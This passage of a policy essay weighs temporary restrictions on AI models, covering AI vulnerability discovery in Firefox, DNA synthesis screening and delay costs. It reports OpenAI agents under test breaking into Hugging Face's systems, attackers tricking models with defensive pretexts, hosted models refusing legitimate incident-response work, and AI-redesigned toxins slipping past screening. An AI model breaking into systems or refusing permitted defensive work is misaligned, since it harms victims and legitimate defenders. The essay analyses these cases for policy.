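In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), Holley is optimistic about the long run. He argues that attackers have had the advantage because defenders could never check everything. Automated tools covered some parts of the code poorly, and few experts could read those parts themselves. Now that a model can do the experts' work cheaply, he thinks defenders can find every flaw, because "the defects are finite."

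He also doesn't expect superhuman models to uncover flaws that no human could find. Engineers designed Firefox in modules so that people could understand it, and Mozilla had seen no AI-discovered bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

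Fuzzing offers some precedent for this. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers, which anyone could download, have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so fuzzing became mainly a defensive technique. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

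The other view is that defenders will have to redefine readiness for every model. Holley's evidence does not rule this out. A model about as good as the best human researchers should be expected to find the kinds of flaws they could find, so its results are weak evidence of what a better model would find. And even if the number of flaws is finite, there could be enough of them to last through many generations of models.

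Even the newest models miss known flaws. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, missing about 190, and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. Mozilla's own search also misses flaws. Its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (October 2026) credits an OpenAI researcher with at least six high-impact flaws, most of them in the browser's JavaScript engine.

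Software also keeps changing, so Mozilla plans to scan each change before adding it to Firefox. This would let it catch many new flaws before attackers could see them. But Holley warns in a footnote that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding flaws may then grow as fast as models' ability to find them.

Defenders can avoid part of this race by removing whole classes of flaws. Researchers had broken out of Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla froze these templates by default in the browser's privileged process instead of fixing each case separately. It later found in its logs that AI models had tried this route many times and failed. Such a change also blocks flaws nobody has found yet, so a better model is less likely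 to undo the progress.

The most direct way to test which view is right would be to run each new model on the same old version of Firefox, with the same computing budget and harness, and publish the number of flaws found at each severity level. Because the code would stay fixed, newly written flaws would not affect the counts. If the number of serious flaws that earlier models had missed fell steadily toward zero over several generations, Holley's view would look right. If it stayed level or rose, defenders could not expect to finish finding them.

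Another test is to compare the results of independent searches, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and another finds 50. If 40 of the 50 are among the first team's 200, the first team has found about 80% of all the flaws, and the total is about 250. If only 10 are, the total is about 1,000. The method tends to underestimate the total, because both teams find the easy flaws and may miss the same hard ones. According to Anthropic, a security firm found that one in six confirmed bugs from Mythos 5.2 had been missed by every other frontier model it tested. At least one of those models had found the rest, which is mildly encouraging for Holley, but the models may share blind spots.

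### Measuring readiness for a trigger

A readiness trigger is still possible while models improve. Before one model's weights are published, defenders need to be ready for the flaws that model can find. Later models don't add to those flaws, but better tools do. Mozilla's harness got more out of the models it used, and anyone with a downloaded copy could make similar improvements for years. Testing defenses against the newest model available leaves a margin for this. In the illustration, the share of flaws counted as fixed when judging the first-generation model would then be 56% instead of 90%, and software makers would have to fix another 540 flaws to reach 90% again.

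The timing of the measurement also matters. In the growing case, readiness passes 90% before each new model appears and falls well below that afterwards, so an official who checked just before a new model appeared would conclude that the work was done. Measuring readiness when a new model first becomes available to testers would be more informative. If the threshold at that point were 80%, the dwindling case would meet it at the third generation and the growing case never would.

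The trigger for relaxing restrictions should count installed fixes. If users have installed the 900 fixes on 60% of the affected machines, they have removed 54% of the exposure, not 90%, and that share falls to 34% when the next model appears. Flaws in abandoned software should stay in the total until someone replaces or isolates the software, since leaving them out would raise the score without protecting anyone.

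The share of flaws patched depends heavily on which total is used. Anthropic's 629 known patches are 12% of the flaws it has reported but less than 2% of the candidates its models have found, so a score based on reported flaws could improve just because Anthropic reported fewer. Counts of official vulnerability records are no more reliable, because they depend on how bugs are grouped. Mozilla listed the 316 bugs that it found internally and fixed in Firefox 150 under three entries. It has since begun giving each such bug its own entry, so the same fixes would now produce 316 entries.

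## DNA synthesis screening as a condition for relaxing biological restrictions

Vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches, so the condition for relaxing biological restrictions might instead be based on how hard it is to get dangerous materials. The main candidate for such a condition is synthesis screening, in which companies that make synthetic DNA check what customers order and who they are. If every company did this well, an AI model that explained how to build a virus would be less dangerous, because most of its users couldn't get the DNA.

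### What screening checks

To order DNA, a laboratory sends a company the genetic sequence as a text file, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* divides screening into two parts. Sequence screening checks the order for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening verifies the buyer's identity and checks whether the order has a legitimate scientific purpose.

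According to *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens, for example to develop vaccines. So when screening software flags an order, the company has to find out what the customer wants it for. This process doesn't cover benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, because no company handles the individual orders.

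Synthetic DNA is a bottleneck because the information is already public. Stewart gives the example of smallpox in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Only two high-security sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the natural virus, but its genome is on the internet, and in 2017 scientists recreated the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The price has also fallen. The DNA for the first synthetic poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002, and the equivalent now costs less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

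The IFP report was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects. With research partners, they compared more than 200 possible intervention points, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. A DNA order also reveals something about the buyer's intentions, unlike an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies worldwide make DNA as long as a gene.

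### Screening in place of limits on AI

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan come close to proposing DNA screening as a substitute for restrictions on AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI may supply information, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They argue that governments can target these requirements, including through better DNA screening, without strong controls on AI development. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel propose assessing whether each open model is safe to release under current conditions, and they count stricter DNA screening among the defenses that would improve those conditions. NTIA's 2024 template also used the availability of materials as one of two indicators for deciding whether to restrict models.

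None of them gives a precise threshold, such as the share of DNA companies that must screen before a developer may drop a particular safeguard. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of them to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But it presents these targets as a way to gain time for vaccines and protective equipment, and doesn't tie them to any limit on AI.

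AI companies have their own reasons to support screening. In June 2026, their chief executives joined scientists and former officials in calling for a legal mandate, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that the burden would fall mainly on DNA companies rather than AI developers, and argues that this is an advantage because the US and China could agree on screening without giving up anything important in AI.

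### The law in late 2026

The first American rules were conditions on federal research funding. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), required funding agencies to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA only from companies that attested to following its practices.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, a stricter standard was due to take effect on October 13, 2026. It covered sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on October 2 that the government had still not issued the promised guidance.

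The replacement U.S. DNA screening policy came on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, describes the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives the earlier rule on sequence length.

| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of November 2026 |
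|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides (letters of genetic code) at first | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Software that NIST has verified, plus test attacks by NIST |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | New machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorized |

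Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. A grant recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Screening may be getting cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. But Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips the checks may still win the order. The policy also depends on NIST getting enough money, and a later administration can change it.

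Congress could close the main gap. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop DNA synthesizers, regardless of the buyer. Congress had passed neither bill when NTI wrote on November 12. Gammack also mentions a California bill with similar requirements, but fears that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around.

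The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would mostly loosen regulation, but IFP reports that it includes screening as a core security provision. Britain has issued guidance, and IFP says the British government has made mandatory screening a priority. New Zealand has introduced legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP knows of one German company that adopted better screening software for this reason.

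By IFP's count, the United States has 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, China has 33% and the EU has 11%. If all three required screening and every company complied, about 69% of these companies would screen orders. To reach 80%, more than a third of the companies elsewhere would also have to screen.

### Tests of companies and software

In the best-known test of DNA companies, Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues placed disguised orders with 38 companies for DNA from which a laboratory could reconstruct the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that 36 were willing to supply it, including 12 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders.

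The consortium called the study misleading. The companies knew that the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories, and the consortium said its members had screened the sequences and the customer correctly. The objection is partly fair, because a well-known laboratory may have good reason to study influenza, and the companies might have treated a stranger differently. The test still shows that a disguised order from a trusted customer usually got through in 2024.

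IFP says that several unpublished studies, conducted with government and industry, confirmed that screening was too weak to stop a determined buyer. Outsiders can't check these studies, which the researchers kept private partly to avoid exposing weaknesses. In 2025, IFP also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and no one asked any questions. This is only an anecdote, but it answers the consortium's objection because a shared office is not a prominent laboratory.

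In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues on a Microsoft-led team used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. They ran more than 70,000 of the variants through four screening programs, which missed many. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

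The researchers did this entirely on computers, so they didn't show that any variant they tested was dangerous. According to IFP, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function in laboratory tests. In June 2026 IFP therefore considered evasion with AI less urgent than companies that don't screen at all. Sentinel Bio was more worried by November, when Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents might have made many current screening methods inadequate without further repairs. They also said that checking gene-length orders isn't enough by itself, and that they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped.

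*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free screening system and predicts that screening will limit access to pandemic agents for many years, though advances in protein design will gradually weaken it. A score of 97% therefore becomes outdated, much like the share of Firefox flaws that have been repaired when a better model appears.

### Goodhart effects

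A government that made DNA synthesis screening a condition for relaxing biological restrictions on AI would need a way to measure it. The share of orders screened would understate the risk from the buyers it is meant to stop, because they can seek out a company that doesn't screen. Suppose 20 companies of equal size sell DNA, and 19 of them check every order. Then 95% of orders are checked. A buyer who picks a company at random has a 5% chance of avoiding a check, but one who seeks out the twentieth company is certain to avoid it.

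NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* estimates that the consortium's members hold about 80% of the world market, so roughly one order in five goes unscreened. If IFP's 80% target counted orders instead of companies, the industry might already have met it, even though IFP considers current screening inadequate.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in monetary policy that a measure tends to lose its meaning once decisions depend on it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of this Goodhart effect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and a screening trigger could suffer from all of them.

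The regressional kind comes from noise, because anyone who acts on unusually good readings will tend to pick the lucky ones. Suppose DNA companies catch 88% of dangerous orders, and officials will relax a restriction the first time the companies catch at least 90 in a monthly test of 100. Chance alone produces such a result about one month in three, so the companies would almost certainly pass within a year without improving.

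In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds in familiar conditions fails in unfamiliar ones. Similarity to a known pathogen is a fair guide to danger among natural sequences, but *Beyond sequence similarity* warns that AI can design proteins that function without resembling anything known. A screening program could therefore score 100% on known pathogens and still miss a new design. The paper proposes that software predict what a sequence does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case.

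A causal Goodhart effect occurs when officials raise a measure without raising what it used to indicate. Suppose the companies that now volunteer for a screening certificate also tend to employ specialists who investigate suspicious customers. If a government makes the certificate compulsory, every company will have one, but many will still have no specialists. The share of certified companies will rise much faster than the chance of stopping an attacker.

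In the adversarial kind, someone whose aims differ from the officials' acts on the measure. The buyer who looks for the twentieth company is one example. Others may want the score to rise. An AI company that would profit from looser rules could pay for certification at the DNA companies that are easiest to certify. Coverage would go up, but the twentieth company would carry on as before. Officials can reduce noise by placing more test orders, but adversaries will respond to whatever officials measure.

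### Partial coverage and secrecy

IFP argues that screening DNA orders still helps when one company is careless, because buyers often can't tell which companies screen, and a refused order can lead to an investigation. Similarly, car theft fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars carried a hidden tracking device, because thieves didn't know which cars had one.

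IFP's model of a buyer who may try repeatedly supports part of this. In a simplified version, let c be the share of companies that screen and e the share of dangerous orders they catch. A buyer who chooses at random succeeds on one attempt with probability f = 1 − ce. If each refusal has a chance k of stopping the buyer for good, the probability of eventual success is

P = f / (f + k(1 − f))

If IFP's targets are read as c = 0.8 and e = 0.9, then f, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.28. Refused buyers who face no consequences can keep trying until they succeed. If each refusal has a 50% chance of stopping a buyer for good, the buyer eventually succeeds 44% of the time. If that chance is 90%, the buyer succeeds 30% of the time. Reporting suspicious orders to the police therefore matters about as much as refusing them. The calculation leaves out people who never try to buy because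 they fear being caught, and IFP expects there to be many of them.

All of this depends on buyers not knowing which companies screen. IFP warns against publishing a list of those that do, since buyers could work out from it which companies don't. But the new American policy directs grant recipients to buy from certified suppliers, so they need a way to identify those suppliers, and other buyers could presumably use it too. A law covering every supplier would avoid the problem within the United States.

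A readiness trigger creates the same conflict, because the public can't verify a score without details that may help an attacker. Officials could publish a national total and keep each company's result secret, but people would then have to trust whoever calculated the total.

### Better measures

Several measures would be harder to satisfy than the share of orders checked, although people could game each of them.

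| Measure | What it adds | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced test orders | Shows what companies do, rather than what they promise | Companies learn to recognize the testers |
| The worst company's result | Matches a buyer who looks for the weakest supplier | Whoever defines the list leaves weak suppliers off it |
| Share of all benchtop machines with working controls | Includes DNA that nobody ships | Officials count only new machines |
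| Whether a test team can get a harmless stand-in from any source | Covers the whole market at once | Officials hire a weak team or give it too little time |

The dispute over the influenza test shows that what a test measures depends on who places the order. Orders from a famous university mainly test the software, while orders from an unknown buyer also test how the supplier checks customers. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, recommended that an outside body assess each supplier's sequence screening before grant recipients could buy from it. NIST's test attacks go further toward outside assessment, but a supplier that doesn't want federally funded customers doesn't have to take part.

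The worst score is also the one most affected by chance. Suppose all 200 companies catch 95% of dangerous orders, and each receives ten test orders. There is about a 90% chance that at least one company will miss three or more through bad luck. A trigger based on the worst score would then almost never be met, so testers would need to send more orders to any company that did badly. An American list that omitted foreign suppliers would err in the other direction, making screening look better than it is across the market buyers actually face.

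Old benchtop DNA synthesizers could make screening coverage look more complete than it is for years. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the November policy covers newly made machines but not the many already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins but doesn't require them. If laboratories had 1,000 old machines without controls and bought 500 new ones with them, officials could report that 100% of new machines had controls, though only a third of all machines did. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines.

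### How much a good score would justify

Even a reliable measure would cover only one step toward a biological attack. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many, because people can make a dangerous pathogen without synthesizing its DNA from scratch. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which also help in a natural pandemic. IFP considers controls on collections of live pathogens comparably important. RAND, a research organization, recommends combining limits on AI access with screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

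A hypothetical example shows why screening supports only partial relaxation. Suppose 80% of the biological risk from AI misuse runs through synthetic DNA, and screening stops 72% of those attempts. The remaining risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.28, or about 42% of the original. If looser limits on AI then doubled the number of capable attackers, the risk would rise to about 85% of its level before screening, and if they tripled it, to about 127%. The risk would be higher still if attackers switched to routes without screening.

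The difficulty of laboratory work also provides some protection, at least for now. IFP describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some using AI models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but novices who used them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. IFP expects newer models to help more. If they do, fewer attackers will fail for lack of skill, and preventing attacks will depend more on screening.

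Better screening would justify loosening some limits before others. A developer could let a hosted model answer more routine biology questions, since a user who learned something dangerous would still need to get the materials. The developer could also tighten the limits again if DNA companies did badly in tests of their screening. The case is weaker for letting a model help design new proteins, which current screening software is least able to recognize. It is weakest for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because screening can lapse when NIST's funding runs out or a new president changes the policy, and published weights can't be withdrawn.

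## What waiting costs, and the defenders of Hugging Face

Restricting a model gives defenders time to patch software and screen DNA orders, but it also deprives people of a model they could have used. This happened to staff at Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI agents under test broke into the company's systems. Hosted models refused to help with much of the investigation into what the agents had done.

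### What the hosted models refused

The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected it with its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out real threats. Afterwards, its staff wanted a model to read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first sent the log to leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

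That account, published on July 16, did not name the models. Forlini reports that a longer account on July 27 identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work."

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the traces the intruder had left, work out which credentials it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

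The refusals delayed Hugging Face, but the company doesn't say by how much and doesn't blame them for any of the damage. The intruder got in before anyone asked a hosted model for help, so the refusals could at most have prolonged the incident. They would have mattered more a month earlier, before Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Staff might then have needed days to learn which credentials the intruder had, and a stolen credential works until someone cancels it.

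OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had begun its investigation with open models before the two companies were in contact. It doesn't discuss the refusals, so the evidence for them is Hugging Face's own account. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter, since its business depends on open models, but its account is plausible because Anthropic designed Fable 5 to divert this kind of request.

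### How people read the incident

In Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code. He wants all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions. His company was more cautious in its written disclosure, where it said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

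David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that American companies shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Five weeks earlier he had defended the government's order against Fable 5, whose safeguards officials considered too weak. A company can address both complaints only if it can distinguish defenders from attackers among its users.

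It is hard to tell defensive work from an attack by the text of a request alone. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into believing they were doing defensive work. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told the news service that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage, and that this disadvantage will grow as open models improve.

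OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for vetted defenders, and encouraged others to apply. OpenAI's later technical report on the incident focused on the company's own security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI conceded in the report that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

### Losses that people can and cannot make up

Besides taking up investigators' time, a restriction can cause harms ranging from a postponed purchase to a death. The evidence for these harms also varies widely in strength.

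| Loss during the delay | Can people recover it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Income and convenience | Mostly, once access opens | Anthropic's customers did without Fable 5 for 18 days in June |
| Investigators' time after an attack | Partly, if they have a substitute | Hugging Face's account, with no figure for the time lost |
| Secrets stolen in a breach that a better-equipped defender would have stopped | No | Conjecture; the refusals at Hugging Face came after the break-in |
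| Business that has settled with another supplier | Slowly, and at some expense | Good evidence of the shift, weak evidence that restrictions caused it |
| Lives that a later treatment can't save | No | Conjecture, based on models and hypothetical cases |

The shift to other suppliers is the best measured of these. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45%.

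Most of that growth came before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so restrictions on hacking models can't have caused it. The Manhattan Institute attributes it mainly to price and to American companies' irregular releases of open models. It also says the leading American laboratories keep even their older weights private, partly because they fear distillation. Withholding those weights is also a restriction, but it protects the laboratories' business more than it protects the public.

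The European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* A customer that left to save that much will not return just because a company relaxes its safeguards.

Revolut could presumably move its engineers back if prices changed, but developers who have built on a model's weights would find switching harder. Hugging Face lists 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and their owners would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on a new base. The dependence also carries security risks. In a 2025 evaluation cited by the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found that outsiders could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the American models it tested. But OpenAI's open model did at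 least as well as every DeepSeek model, so the weakness didn't come from publishing the weights.

### A treatment delayed by one year

The most serious loss is also the hardest to observe. Suppose a restricted model would bring forward by one year a treatment that prevents 10,000 deaths a year. If nobody can use the model, 10,000 people die who would have lived. The loss occurs only once, because after that year the treatment prevents as many deaths as it would have anyway, but nothing later makes up for it.

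This figure needs two corrections. The researchers might have found the treatment just as soon with a public model or with no AI at all. And a restriction with vetted access lets some of them carry on. If n is the chance that they needed the restricted model, and a is the share of the relevant research that vetted access preserves, then

expected deaths from the delay = 10,000 × n × (1 − a)

| Chance the model was needed (n) | Research that vetted access preserves (a) | Expected deaths |
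|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10,000 |
| 20% | 0% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 90% | 200 |
| 5% | 90% | 50 |

All these inputs are invented, and the second is especially easy to overestimate. Even if a company admits the laboratories that publish the most, it can't know which laboratory will make the discovery.

If a restriction on AI delays a drug's discovery by a year, the drug also finishes its clinical trial a year late, unless it would have had to wait for a place in a trial anyway. This is true even if the trial takes eight years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that many medical innovations have to pass through extensive trials and then need more time to reach patients around the world. The trials hide the loss, because the deaths come years after the restriction and nobody can connect a particular patient with it.

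Cass Sunstein's warning that precaution can cause irreversible harm applies fully here. He has often used the example of drug approval, where a strict regulator protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps them from good ones. In his terms, a restriction secures an option, and the harms of securing it here include the expected deaths.

### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Bostrom has worked on this problem for more than two decades, and his answer depends on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might live if civilization spread to other galaxies. Each year's delay in reaching that stage wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of people, but he concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

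If the resources last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of them. Extinction wastes all of them, so reducing its probability by one percentage point saves 1% of them on average. Any delay people could realistically cause is much shorter than 10 million years, so on this view even a tiny improvement in safety justifies it.

Most of the people in that calculation don't exist yet. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people alive today and asks when launching superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, would be best for them. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging.

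In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch gives them 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death forever. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result relies heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

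People can also launch later, after more safety research. In a simplified version of Bostrom's calculation, which ignores the value of the years before launch, the best date depends on the chance of failure, how fast research reduces it, and people's chance of dying while they wait. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. Suppose the chance of failure is 50% and a year's research removes a tenth of it. Waiting a year then raises the chance of a successful launch by 5 percentage points and lowers a person's chance of living to see it by about 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile. At a 20% chance of failure, the gain and the loss are both 2 points, so further waiting brings no benefit. If research removed only a hundredth of the risk each year, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even at a 50% chance of failure.

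In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. Under many assumptions, he therefore recommends building such a system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

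Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so the tests usually expose a very dangerous system but can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even these crude tests improve on a fixed delay, because people can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The same is true of a readiness trigger for relaxing a restriction on misuse.

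His numbers don't apply to such a restriction. Limiting a hacking model to vetted users doesn't stop its developer from building better models or hospitals from using AI to read scans, so very few of the 170,000 daily deaths depend on it. In his model, the danger of misuse is also a reason to launch superintelligence sooner. He thinks that AI just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons, and that a safe superintelligence could protect people. For someone deciding whether to release the weaker AI, the same danger is a reason to wait.

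People with the least time lose the most from delay, and this part of the argument does carry over. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young people who are healthy and comfortable. If society gives priority to the worst off, as it should under many ethical theories, the best launch date is earlier. A restriction on medical uses of AI would likewise fall hardest on patients who can't wait for it to end, and they have little influence over when it does.

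In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote this and feared that an AI catastrophe would kill him before he reached 65, so he too was arguing partly from the interests of people alive today. When Bostrom posted the paper on an internet forum, he said that anyone looking for the best date overall would have to consider other important factors. In what appears to be his reply to a commenter on the paper, he declines to defend counting only existing people as the correct view.

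### How much a narrow restriction avoids

Supporters of restricting first can answer that most of these losses come from broad restrictions, and that a catastrophe would do far more harm than the rest. But the comparison also depends on how much a restriction lowers the probability of a catastrophe. If free access to a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance over the year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, a restriction that halves that chance prevents 500 deaths on average.

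In the example of the delayed treatment, with a 20% chance that researchers needed the model, the same restriction causes 2,000 deaths if nobody has access and 200 if vetted laboratories do. The restriction therefore saves lives overall only if vetted laboratories have access. Even then, it would cause 1,000 deaths, more than it prevents, if the developer blocked biology so broadly that it delayed five such treatments. If the chance of a pandemic were 1 in 1,000 instead, the restriction would prevent 5,000 deaths, more than it causes in any of these cases. Nobody knows that probability to within a factor of ten, so a government can't decide what to do from this calculation. The calculation does show that cheap improvements in access can matter as much as the restriction itself.

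The dispute over Hugging Face led some people to the same conclusion. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that AI companies should replace refusals that apply to everyone with controlled access for different users. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said that no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards.

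That was an overstatement, because by June vetted users of OpenAI's program could get help working out how an attack had happened. But OpenAI added Hugging Face to the program only after the break-in. Enrolling during an attack takes too long. Even for its lowest tier, open since October, Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, and the whole attack lasted about four days.

Defenders therefore have to arrange access before they need it. Hugging Face recommends keeping a capable open model tested and ready on one's own hardware, and Kelley supports this as a backup to hosted models. A company that runs AI systems can do that easily. A hospital or town council is less likely to have the hardware or staff, so applying to a verification program in advance is probably more realistic.

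## Whether temporary restrictions end

The harm from waiting depends on how long the restriction lasts. Critics of restricting first object that a limit meant to last months will last years, because the people who could lift it have little reason to do so. If the critics are right, the strategy may fail by its own standard, since under the illustrative numbers used earlier it needs at least a 56% chance that someone lifts the restriction from a safe model.

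### Powers that outlast a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known version of the objection in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. As the Hoover Institution summarizes it, Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis, the government raised taxes, started spending programs and took on new regulatory powers. It gave up much of this afterwards but never returned to its earlier size, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet effect.

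Applied to AI, the theory predicts that governments will relax restrictions partway. A government might let a model back on the market but keep the reporting duties it imposed with the ban. Similarly, the Commerce Department withdrew its June 2026 order on Fable 5 in return for continuing commitments from Anthropic.

According to the Mercatus Center, Higgs held that whether people accept or resist a permanent expansion of government after a crisis depends on the ideas of the time. In early 2026 Anthropic described an American political climate that favored competitiveness and growth over AI safety, which should make new restrictions less likely to last. A serious attack could change that climate quickly.

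### Why people keep a restriction in place

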